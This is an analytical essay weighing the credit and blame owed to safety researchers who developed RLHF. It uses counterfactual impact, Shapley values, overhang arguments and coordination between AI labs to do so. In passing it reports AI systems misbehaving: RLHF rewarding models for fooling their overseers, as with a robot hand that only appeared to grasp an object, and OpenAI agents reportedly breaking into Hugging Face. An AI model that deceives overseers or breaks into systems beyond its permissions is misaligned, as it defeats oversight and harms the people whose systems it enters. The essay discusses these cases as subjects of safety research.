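The same caution applies to the large rise in 2025. By then companies had released several generations of better models, and the leading ones were earning substantial revenue. A few very large deals also made up much of the total, including the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March. ChatGPT contributed to some of this, but so did the models' growing abilities, which would have attracted investors anyway. The total also changed by more than $50 billion between every pair of years in the table, so nobody could detect a $10 billion effect.

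Investment shifted more clearly towards generative AI. Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). Three years earlier it had been less than $5 billion, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Global trends in AI investment and enterprise deployment*. Total AI investment did not rise over the same period. This fits Habryka's idea that ChatGPT drew money towards work closer to AGI, although image generators and GPT-4 will have had some of the same effect.

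The growth rate also affects how many weeks a given sum is worth. If something raises investment by a fraction *x* for good, and investment grows by a fraction *g* each year, then investment reaches every later level sooner by

$$\text{weeks} = 52 \times \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 2024's growth rate of 26 percent, a 2 to 5 percent rise in investment equals about 4 to 11 weeks of growth. At 2025's rate of 130 percent, it equals only 1 to 3 weeks, because investment would have reached the higher level sooner anyway. Both ranges are probably too high, since money is not the only thing that limits progress. But they span most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates, and the two may have disagreed partly because they had different growth rates in mind.

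The formula also shows that even a short acceleration can involve a very large sum. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that ChatGPT's launch funnelled many billions of dollars into AI, and calls it one of the most acceleratory events in the field's history. If the launch moved the whole investment boom forward by four weeks, it added about $36 billion of investment in 2025 alone.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

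All of these estimates assume that the weeks gained in 2022 will still count when powerful AI arrives. Christiano thinks many of them will not, because avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang, with companies later rushing to catch up from a lower level of spending. He would much rather the first training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since companies that have spent only $1 billion can quickly spend ten times as much. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he cares more about a slow final stretch than a late start. In his essay, he estimates that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

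In his 2026 reply, Ngo starts from the simplest model of progress, in which doing things earlier lets people do more later. Early progress slows later progress only if something else is in short supply by then. Ngo complains that safety researchers were trying to increase the supply of nearly everything. They had cited overhangs to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and better public understanding of AI, and some were also seeking more visas for AI researchers. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", where the limit on later progress is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to speed up.

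That left computer hardware, which takes years to build. Ngo thinks this defence is failing as well, because AI has attracted so much money that companies are expanding the supply of chips too. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a hardware overhang, and later hearing of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo also points out that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress runs away without any new hardware. If that happens, a shortage of chips will not have kept anyone safe. (Ngo does not expect it himself.)

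One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. The commenter wrote that everyone agreed faster progress now would bring AGI sooner, but that AGI would then arrive when the world had fewer chips, so AI would pass through the most dangerous stage more slowly. The commenter said this would be true even of a software-only singularity, because it would have less hardware to run on.

That is a better version of the argument, but accelerating AI by a few weeks has only a small effect. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and AI progress is proportional to it. If AI reaches the dangerous stage four weeks sooner, about 5 percent less hardware is available when that stage begins. A stage that would have lasted a year then lasts about two weeks longer, and one that would have lasted two months lasts only about three days longer. For the acceleration to be a net benefit,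 a week during the dangerous stage has to be worth at least two ordinary weeks in the first case, which is easy to believe, and about nine in the second.

The extra time disappears if the acceleration also leads companies to build chips sooner, and the commenter conceded that this could undermine the argument. ChatGPT seems likely to have had this effect, given how much companies have spent on data centres since. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defends much of Christiano's record, wrote that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Christiano's view that overhangs cancel most of the benefit of delay now seems overstated, though they may still justify reducing *A* slightly.

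### What a lost week costs

In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Christiano and others now take seriously the idea that a software-only singularity is imminent. If AGI is that close, each week is a larger share of the time left to prepare.

Four weeks is 0.4 percent of the time left to prepare if AGI arrives twenty years after ChatGPT, and 1.1 percent if it arrives after seven. But a shorter timeline also reduces the number of weeks at stake, because a lasting speed-up has less time to build up. Progress that is 1 percent faster gains about ten weeks over twenty years but fewer than four over seven. AGI may also be easier to build than people expected in 2023, so a short forecast is not evidence that ChatGPT sped up progress more than they thought.

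The harm also depends on which week is lost. In his footnote, Christiano argues that having a ChatGPT-style awakening a week earlier did no major harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening in a week of 2018. This makes sense if the safety work and political attention that followed the awakening also came a week earlier, since the world then loses only a week from before it, when little was being done. But some preparations depend on the calendar, because elections come on fixed dates and new researchers need years of training. For these, the lost week comes at the end, when far more people are working on the problem and each week matters more. If only a few years are left, slow institutions have less time to catch up, so more of the loss comes in this later period.

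Losing even a single week could then do great harm. Suppose that one more year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 5 percentage points. One week would lower it by about a tenth of a point, saving roughly 8 million lives on average. Someone who thinks the necessary safety work can't start until the systems exist would expect an extra year to hardly help, and would put the figure far lower. People disagree about the benefit of an extra year at least as much as they disagree about the number of weeks.

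## When credit and blame should be discounted differently

Applying a single discount to benefit and harm, as in (1 − *p*)(*B* − *H*), assumes that others would have produced the same method, and that its benefit and harm would have been delayed equally and reduced in proportion to the delay. RLHF may not fit these assumptions. For example, a company might otherwise have built a cruder method that pleased customers nearly as much but was of little use to alignment researchers.

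To allow for this, let *p*₁ be the share of the benefit that the world would have had without the researchers' work, and *p*₂ the share of the harm. The net impact of their work is

$$(1 - p_1)B - (1 - p_2)H$$

If *B* is 10 and *H* is 12, as in the earlier example, and *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.9, the result is 5 − 1.2, or +3.8. Swapping *p*₁ and *p*₂ gives −5. With a single discount for both *B* and *H*, the result could never be above zero.

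The table shows how far apart the shares must be before this project does net good.

| Share of the harm that would have happened anyway (*p*₂) | Net impact is positive if *p*₁ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 |

If half the harm would have happened anyway, the shares have to differ by more than 10 percentage points. If 90 percent would have happened anyway, a difference of just over 2 points is enough. Nobody can estimate either share that precisely, so people who defend highly replaceable work can nearly always find a difference big enough to make it look good.

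In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments of this kind to an investor's promise to stay in a stock market bubble while it grows and sell before it bursts. He thinks both are hard to judge because one's own decisions and other people's affect each other, and he doesn't trust himself or almost anyone else in the field to reason about them. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, but it supports discounting credit and blame equally by default. Anyone who wants different discounts should give a reason and show that it applies to the work in question.

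### A head start on harder problems

Christiano's main reason is that, in his view, doing RLHF early let alignment researchers "get started on the next thing". Debate builds directly on RLHF, and so does *recursive reward modelling*, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help them judge the next one. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he adds that early results help researchers choose what to work on. He thinks a lot of older alignment research was needed only if learning from human judgements took an impractical amount of data.

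If he is right, *p*₁ is low, because research that starts years late may not be finished when people need it. *p*₂ is higher, because RLHF had little commercial value in the early years and companies would have developed it once that changed.

His own account weakens the first half of this. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a question into parts, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, because researchers could have waited for someone else to do RLHF and worked on approaches that suit smaller models in the meantime.

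A head start in RLHF lets debate research start earlier only if the models are good enough. Suppose the safety researchers had RLHF working on language in 2019, others would have managed it in 2022, and models capable of useful debate also arrived in 2022. Debate research then starts in 2022 either way and gains nothing from the three-year lead. If the models had arrived in 2021, it would have gained one year.

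Some research could start immediately. Stiennon and colleagues had already found in 2020 that summaries get worse when a model optimises too hard against its reward model. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team writes in a comment under *What just happened?* that they studied this kind of failure instead of working on WebGPT or ChatGPT. Engineers also learned how to run such experiments. So *p*₁ was below 1, but the benefit Christiano cared about most came later than he planned, and others would have supplied more of it than he expected.

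A commenter in the same discussion objected more broadly to the value of being early. Companies will sooner or later face an incident like the one METR investigated in August 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident gets the attention of executives and politicians and gives researchers real misbehaviour to study. The commenter argued that if safety-minded people had not helped companies move faster, this would have happened later, but people would have had about as much time afterwards to use the attention and evidence.

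Whether that is true depends on how far the work brings forward RLHF (*D*) and powerful AI (*d*), because researchers gain *D* − *d* of extra time to use the method. The objection assumes that *D* and *d* are about equal, but for RLHF alone *D* was probably one to three years, while estimates of *d* centre on about a week and reach eight weeks at most. The objection is much stronger against all the help that safety-minded people gave AI companies, taken together. One estimate of how far that help brought powerful AI forward went as high as 24 to 48 months, which would leave researchers no extra time.

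Ngo suspects that arguments from timing can also be circular. In his toy example, someone defends RLHF because it leaves more time later for work like RLHF, which is good because RLHF is good. Christiano avoids this circularity by naming debate and related methods as what he wanted to reach, so his head start is only as valuable as those methods turn out to be.

### The method that would have replaced RLHF

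Christiano also thinks his team's work steered the field towards a better method than the alternative, which he described as "more hacky", with "no knob to change the reward function". In RLHF, the reward model is separate, so researchers can replace its source of judgements, for example with people assisted by an AI, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. A model that only imitates approved answers has no such part to replace or study.

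This reason matters because substitutes account for most of *p*₂. In the middle estimate of ChatGPT's effect, RLHF was responsible for 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent, of the acceleration. *p*₂ is therefore 0.73, mainly because a chatbot trained with something like FeedME would have attracted nearly as much attention. If *B* is 10 and *H* is 12, RLHF did more good than harm as long as the substitute would have given alignment researchers less than about 68 percent of the benefit.

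It is hard to say whether a replacement for RLHF would have let researchers study how reward models fail. FeedME would not have, because it had no reward model. But the university teams that came closest to inventing RLHF independently, in translation and summarising, did train reward models, and Google's LaMDA had a model that predicted people's ratings. If the replacement had come from Google or one of those teams, researchers would have had roughly the same kind of model to study.

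Some of Christiano's plans may not have needed RLHF either. Ngo points out that Christiano's theoretical case for iterated amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, and that OpenAI's papers added RLHF because it performed better. Supervised fine-tuning might therefore have been nearly as good a starting point for amplification, which would make *p*₁ higher.

RLHF's flexibility helps companies as well as researchers. Habryka argues that RLHF mattered commercially because engineers could train for a wider range of goals, including not saying controversial things. If so, a cruder substitute would have sold worse, and *p*₂ falls along with *p*₁. Christiano replied that supervised data gives finer control over what a model does, but that supervised fine-tuning works less well. This supports his position on *p*₂ but is in slight tension with his praise of RLHF's flexibility.

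Other critics think the replacement would have been safer. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in a 2025 discussion that people often solve visible safety problems in ways that make the hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as his central example. Training a system on human approval rewards it for fooling people as well as for doing what they want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the world would otherwise have used a method without this fault, *p*₁ could be greater than 1, meaning that the researchers left the world less safe than it would have been without their work.

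Christiano answers that people would not have left the problems in plain view without RLHF, because there would be "a thousand other hacks to try first". He also argues that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of systems misleading their overseers, and that researchers can still train models without it when they want to see the problems it hides. He thinks RLHF is probably not more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness, though he is uncertain and expects any difference to be small.

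Microsoft's handling of Sydney supports his point about the hacks. Limiting the length of conversations hid the chatbot's faults at least as thoroughly as RLHF would have, and nobody learned from it how to fix them. The likely replacements for RLHF were therefore not clearly safer, nor clearly much worse for research, so the form of the method is a weak reason to set *p*₁ far from *p*₂ in either direction.

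### Research that takes years in sequence

People who do work that advances both safety and capabilities often appeal to *differential technological development*. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes this as the idea that humanity should reduce the development of dangerous technologies and accelerate those that enhance safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Applied to a single project, the idea seems to permit any work that advances alignment more than it advances capabilities.

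Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has mostly studied the theory of alignment, rejects that inference in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He asks readers to suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these by working on separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

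If AGI is 26 years away, the long projects have just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years leaves them a year short, even if researchers complete all 900 years of the other work in exchange. Soares thinks people who offer two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress are usually making this bad trade.

He expects theoretical work to be the slow kind, because a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times, and sometimes a new generation has to grow up with one set of concepts before the field can replace it. His example is general relativity, which is hard to get without one person thinking for years. Observing how existing AI systems behave is the fast kind, because thousands of people can do it at once.

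Most RLHF research looks like the fast kind. If so, *p*₁ is high, because many more people will want to do such work once AI is visibly dangerous. The argument doesn't change *p*₂, but it raises *H*, since every week of acceleration takes a week from research that nobody can speed up. Soares addresses *p*₂ in a footnote, where he writes that mainstream research is less likely to change the arrival of AGI by much, because someone else would probably have had the same idea within months or years. RLHF was mainstream by 2022, so his own argument implies that the researchers who developed it deserve less blame for the harm.

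The loss depends on how much sooner AGI arrives. Suppose the slow research is equally likely to finish in any week from ten years before AGI arrives to ten years after. Bringing AGI forward by one week then lowers the chance of finishing in time by 1 in 1,040, or about 0.1 percentage points. Eight weeks would lower it by about 0.8 points, and two years, the loss in Soares's example, by 10. For RLHF alone, the same reasoning gives a loss that a modest benefit could outweigh, but only if the benefit helps with whatever is holding alignment back.

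A commenter asked whether building AGI also has slow parts. If it does, only progress on those brings AGI closer, so researchers who do the fast work on both alignment and capabilities do little to hasten it. The commenter guessed that Soares would answer that AGI needs few years of slow work, if any. The history of RLHF fits that answer fairly well. ChatGPT came five years after the first paper, but most of the wait was for larger models, which companies could get sooner by spending more.

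Another objection was that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can split up their work, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. One reply was that the examples fit because alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. On this view, many engineers could help once someone does.

Christiano's plan complicates the division between fast and slow work because it is also a sequence, with RLHF first and debate or amplification afterwards. Finishing the first step early should save time overall, which in Soares's terms would be a reason to put *p*₁ low. But after the first step the researchers had to wait for better models, so computing power, rather than years of thought, limited the sequence at that stage.

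AI systems might also do decades of the slow research in months. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes some comfort in the fact that capabilities research is hard to automate for some of the same reasons as alignment research, such as the difficulty of checking the results. He also warns that broad automation of science could come too late, when AI is improving too fast to leave enough time for alignment. If automation comes in time, a calendar week lost in 2022 matters much less than Soares thinks.

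### Problems that companies would solve anyway

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, until someone has solved it. *Illegible* problems are so obscure or hard to understand that they may release the system, or allow its release, anyway. Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value because it brings the release date forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

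One commenter called this an application of replaceability, but Dai's argument also requires that an outside researcher solve a legible problem sooner than the company would have. If the company would have solved it at the same moment anyway, the researcher has done neither good nor harm. If the researcher solves it sooner, and the company would have waited for a solution before releasing its system, the work adds no safety and only brings the release forward. So *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is less than 1, and the net impact is −(1 − *p*₂)*H*. With *H* at 12 and *p*₂ at 0.9, that is −1.2.

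Several commenters doubted that leaders wait. One pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a 200-million-dollar contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Let *g* be the chance that a company would have held its product back until someone solved the problem. If it would have, an early solution does only harm. If it would have released the product regardless, an early solution makes the product safer without changing the date. With a single *p* for the chance that others would have found the solution just as soon, the net impact is

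$$(1 - p)\big[(1 - g)B - gH\big]$$

With *B* at 10 and *H* at 12, the work does net harm when *g* is above about 0.45. This favors RLHF, because a better product attracts more money even if nobody was holding it back.

In the RLHF case, *g* seems to have been fairly low. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 long before it had InstructGPT. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the web without RLHF, and Microsoft launched Sydney with faults that users found within days. But a commenter under *What just happened?* argued that companies can't release a model they can't align, and that without releases they lose the profits and investment that fund the next model. That may be truer of later models, which can do more damage. RLHF probably did more harm by making ChatGPT more popular than by allowing an earlier release.

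The legibility of a problem also changes over time, and Dai warns that work on it can quickly go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought RLHF was impractical, so companies were hardly waiting for it. By 2022, OpenAI's customers wanted models that followed instructions. Dai's argument therefore counts much more against InstructGPT than against the 2017 paper. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time of InstructGPT, but his team had prepared RLHF for use in products.

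In a footnote on RLHF, Dai gives what he takes to be Christiano's answer. Solving an obscure problem, such as how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge, may require solving more obvious ones first, including how to align today's models. Dai would dispute the details of this dependency and question how promising the existing approaches to the obscure problem are. He would also ask Christiano whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's presumed answer also depends on the head start, and his admission about GPT-3 weakens it here too, because the prerequisite was ready before researchers could do much with it.

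There are also legible problems that companies won't solve well by themselves. One commenter gave the example of the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic would release a model on schedule even if that document were mediocre, so a philosopher who improved it would make the model better without speeding up its release. Then *p*₁ is low and *p*₂ is close to 1, the reverse of Dai's case. Setting the discounts therefore requires knowing what the company would have done if the problem had remained unsolved, not just whether the problem is well known.

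### Harm from training language models

Christiano takes more seriously the charge that people motivated by safety helped to train language models at all. Even proof that RLHF was inevitable would not answer this charge, because each route by which the researchers affected AI progress has its own size and its own discount. Suppose that helping to train language models did 20 units of harm, 70 percent of which would have happened anyway. That route subtracts another 6 units, which lowers the project's score from +3.8 to −2.2.

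The two routes were hard to separate in practice. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling up language models because it was working while GPT-2 was being developed. But researchers could support one route and oppose the other. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Amodei expanded GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported Amodei's strategy of scaling up for the sake of safety research, and Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI.

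It is unclear how much of this scaling would have happened anyway. DeepMind had shown little interest in language models before Irving arrived, which suggests that a few people brought it forward by a year or more. But the falling cost of computing made large models more likely regardless of who was involved. There is no reason to expect the share that would have happened anyway to be the same as for RLHF.

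Scaling also helped safety research. According to Christiano, debate and similar methods needed much larger models, so building them sooner let that research start sooner. But the objection about time is much harder to answer for scaling than for RLHF. RLHF could arrive years earlier while powerful AI arrived perhaps a week earlier. Larger models are themselves steps towards powerful AI, so building them a year earlier might bring powerful AI forward by nearly as much, leaving researchers little extra time to study them.

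Ngo describes another route, through reputation. Christiano had made good predictions about AI and was known for thinking carefully about alignment, and Ngo believes that people took this as evidence in favour of OpenAI's research and overall strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there. If a commercial team had developed RLHF instead, OpenAI would have had the same method without this endorsement. Replaceability therefore removes very little of the blame for any harm the endorsement did, or of the credit if respected safety researchers drew other careful people into the company.

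## How to share credit and blame among groups that could each have done the work

Counterfactual impact gives strange results when several groups could have done the same work. Suppose two laboratories were about to develop RLHF, and each would have done so without the other. Each then has an impact of zero, even though together they produced all of RLHF's effects, good and bad.

Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If we count only what would not have happened without a person, neither had any impact on mathematics. Sempere also imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, where the first copy does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway.

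When an outcome needs every group, by contrast, their counterfactual impacts add up to more than the outcome itself. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave the example of a company that neither of its two founders would have started alone. Each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to two companies. If ChatGPT needed both a very large language model and RLHF, the people who scaled up GPT-3 and the people who developed RLHF can each claim all of its benefits, and critics can blame each group for all of its harm.

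These figures correctly measure what would have changed if one group alone had stayed out, and are wrong only when people read them as shares of a total.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that the groups join a project one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. A group's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining. With two groups, X and Y, there are only two orders. If *v* stands for what the groups in brackets can produce, X's share is

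$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(X, Y) - v(Y)\big]$$

In the earlier figures, RLHF's benefit is 10 and its harm is 12. If either group could have done the work alone, X adds the full benefit of 10 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, for an average of 5. If the work needed both groups, X adds nothing when it joins first and 10 when it joins second, which also averages 5. Its share of the harm is 6 in both cases.

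| Situation and method | Benefit, each group | Harm, each group | Sum for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group was enough, counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Either group was enough, Shapley value | 5 | 6 | 10 and 12 |
| Both groups were needed, counterfactual impact | 10 | 12 | 20 and 24 |
| Both groups were needed, Shapley value | 5 | 6 | 10 and 12 |

Sempere likes this method because the shares always add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. It is also linear, meaning that a group's share of two combined results is the sum of its shares of each. X's share of the net result is therefore 5 − 6, or −1, and the two groups together account for the full −2. The method still treats credit and blame alike, but a laboratory can no longer cancel both by pointing out that the other could have done the work.

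The method also works when the second group is only a possible replacement. If Y would have produced RLHF with probability *p* had X stayed out, X's share is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right)(B - H)$$

The counterfactual formula uses 1 − *p* instead of 1 − *p*/2. When *p* is 0.8, X's score is −0.4 under the counterfactual formula and −1.2 with 1 − *p*/2. Even if another group would certainly have done the work, using 1 − *p*/2 gives X half the score it would get if no other group would have done it.

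With different discounts for benefit and harm, X's Shapley value is halfway between the net value of RLHF and X's counterfactual impact. In the earlier example, where half the benefit but 90 percent of the harm would have happened anyway, it is halfway between −2 and +3.8, or +0.9. A favourable difference between the discounts still raises X's Shapley value, but by half as much as it raises X's counterfactual impact.

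The part that X loses goes to Y, even if Y did nothing. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets. A government department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them and has no other use for the money. The charity's Shapley value is $750,000 and the department's is $250,000, although the department bought no nets. This is a generous way to share credit but hard to accept for blame. If Google would certainly have developed RLHF in 2022, it would get half the blame for the harm done by a method that OpenAI and DeepMind developed.

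### Who counts as a group

The shares also depend on how one counts the groups. Suppose that OpenAI's safety team, DeepMind's safety team and an outside company could each have produced RLHF. If they count as three groups, each gets a third, so the two safety teams together get 6.7 units of benefit and 8 of harm. If the two safety teams count as a single community, they get half, which is 5 units of benefit and 6 of harm.

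In Sempere's example, a charity reminds parents to vaccinate their children and a state government runs the clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Sempere grants in a follow-up, *Shapley Values II* (2020), that groups can gain by splitting up. He would like a method without this flaw, but only the Shapley value has all the properties he started from, so any alternative has to give up one of them.

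It also isn't clear where to stop counting contributors. *Shapley Values II* includes a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen about a woman who saves some puppies from drowning. Her parents were necessary too, and so were their parents, and if they all count, her share of the credit is close to nothing. The history of RLHF has the same problem. The contractors who compared answers were necessary as a group, as were the people who wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from.

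The method also ignores effort. Sempere describes a man who hears of a good project and calls a friend, who then supplies all the money and does all the work. If the project would not have happened without the call, the caller gets half the credit.

For employees, though, the results are sensible. Suppose a company needs one engineer for its RLHF team and three equally good people apply. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual impact of zero, because either of the others would have done it just as well. The company adds nothing only if it joins first, which happens in one of every four orderings, so its Shapley value is 75 percent of the total. Each applicant gets about 8 percent. Being replaceable therefore removes most of an engineer's share, and the company that created the job keeps most of the responsibility for the work.

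### Deciding what to work on

Sempere first proposed that people choose between projects by maximising their Shapley value. The most familiar objection to dividing credit this way comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In Parfit's example, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work together, but one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. If the rescuers divide the credit equally, this person gets credit for 25 lives by joining and 50 by leaving. By this rule the person should leave, even though fifty people would then survive instead of a hundred.

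*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending plain counterfactuals, uses this case to reject all sharing of credit. The case refutes equal shares but not the Shapley value, which takes the fifty lives into account. The rescuer with the alternative adds 50 when joining first, second or third and 100 when joining last, which averages 62.5. That is more than 50, so this person should stay.

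The Shapley value can give bad advice when someone else has already paid for part of a project. *Shapley Values II* quotes a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord, who imagines a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Another donor has already paid $1,000. You can pay the rest or give your $1,000 to a different project that produces 10 units. Your share of the credit for the first project would be half of 15, or 7.5, so if you made a simple use of the Shapley value, you would choose the second project and leave the world 5 units worse off. Ord suggests treating decisions that others have already made as fixed, and sharing credit only for those still open.

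The Shapley value can also reward pointless duplication. Suppose, for simplicity, that RLHF did no harm and was worth 10, and that Google was certain to produce it at the same time as a safety team could. The team could instead do neglected work worth 4. Its Shapley value would be 5 for RLHF and 4 for the neglected work. If it chose the higher value, it would work on RLHF, and the world would get 10 units instead of 14.

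But counterfactual reasoning can also lead to worse outcomes. Suppose each of the four rescuers in Parfit's case could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people. They would save 200 people separately but only 100 together. If the other three will stay whatever happens, counterfactual reasoning implies that each rescuer should stay, because leaving would save fifty people and let a hundred die. Sempere uses a similar case with twenty people to argue for the Shapley value. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that people must account for how others will respond. If the others would leave as soon as one person did, leaving would save 200 people, and counterfactual reasoning would recommend it.

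That answer is right, but only if the others can respond in time. A reader of the essay more usefully distinguished a rule for sharing credit from a rule for making decisions. The Shapley value suits someone dividing a prize for alignment research, because the shares must add up to the prize, and counterfactual impacts may add up to nothing or to double. Counterfactual impact suits someone choosing a project, who needs to know what will change, including what other people will do in response.

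### Replacements who reason the same way

Predicting other people's responses is especially hard when they are making the same prediction about you. Ngo suspects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by saying that someone else would do it if they did not. In *What just happened?* he points out that the others most likely to do it were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and were defending their own work in the same way. He calls this a colossal coordination failure.

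Suppose that three laboratories, all run by people worried about AI, could launch the first popular chatbot, and that nobody else could for some time. Each thinks that each of the other two has a 70 percent chance of launching. The chance that at least one of them will is

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$$

Each lab therefore concludes that its own launch adds only 9 percent of the harm, or about 1.1 of the 12 units. If all three act on this reasoning, together they will cause all 12 units but acknowledge only about 3.

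Parfit analysed choices with this structure in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. When two laboratories both launch and either launch would have been enough to start a race, they are in what he calls a flat valley, where neither can improve the outcome alone but both could together. He argues that each should then choose the act that would be best if the other did the same, if there is any chance that the other will. Holding back cannot make the outcome worse and might make it better.

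Holding back usually has a downside, though, because a laboratory that waits may lose staff, money and influence to a rival it considers less careful. Parfit notes that even a small downside changes the problem, because holding back alone now makes things worse. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush that followed. Anthropic could not have known this in advance, and if OpenAI had reasoned the same way, the outcome might have been different.

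Ngo advises people to choose as though deciding for a much larger group. Some of his reasons are causal. People copy each other, and a respected researcher who joins a project makes it more acceptable for others to join. He also argues that people who think alike tend to reach the same decision even if they never communicate. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the other two laboratories will do whatever yours does, and that otherwise they behave as before. Launching then accounts for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 55 percent of the harm, instead of 9 percent.

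People disagree about whether that kind of correlation should count. Ord's suggestion treats a rival's settled decision as part of the background. Sempere answers that this invites manipulation, because anyone who commits first can steer everyone else. For example, an AI company that loudly commits to building a dangerous system gives its competitors an excuse, because they can truthfully say the system would be built without them. But Parfit also warns that ignoring what other people will do can be disastrous, and a small laboratory that acts as if it were deciding for the whole industry may give up its influence for nothing.

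Jan Kulveit, whose research group kept quiet about its ideas for improving language models, replied to Ngo with another objection, a practical one. He said most people cannot healthily sustain such sacrifices for long. In his experience, they start to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, and being intelligent only helps them find better justifications. He would prefer to change the incentives. Ngo answered that he is mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for everyone else.

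With the earlier estimates of 1 − *p* (0.3 for Christiano alone and 0.9 for all the safety researchers), Christiano's impact through RLHF is 0.3 × (10 − 12), or −0.6. The community's is 0.9 × (10 − 12), or −1.8, which is three times as large.

This gap creates a new way to cheat. A movement can list RLHF among its achievements, while each member answers criticism by saying that a colleague would have done the work. Counting the movement's 90 percent share of the benefit but only an individual's 30 percent share of the harm gives 9 − 3.6, or +5.4, even if nobody lies about replaceability.

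### Responsibility for replaceable work

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons for that reason, believing the other person would be equally able. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the excuse entirely. But he thought people who use it often overlook side effects, such as how refusing might influence others.

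Glover also showed how easily people confuse a tiny effect with no effect. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. Similarly, if a thousand engineers each bring powerful AI forward by half an hour, they bring it forward by about three weeks, so none of them is excused because half an hour is too small to matter. Replaceability is a different excuse, because a bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean in every bowl, whereas an engineer who stays away and is instantly replaced doesn't delay AI at all.

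Bernard Williams objected to judging such choices by consequences alone. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. George opposes the research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more eagerly. Suppose that George would do 10 units of harm in the job and his rival 12. Taking the job then has a counterfactual impact of +2, and George seems to deserve credit for helping to make chemical weapons. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do if we refuse.

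This objection has little force against Christiano, who believed in his project and so was acting on his deepest commitments, not betraying them as George would be. It has more force against anyone who thought launching a chatbot was harmful but helped launch one because a rival was about to.

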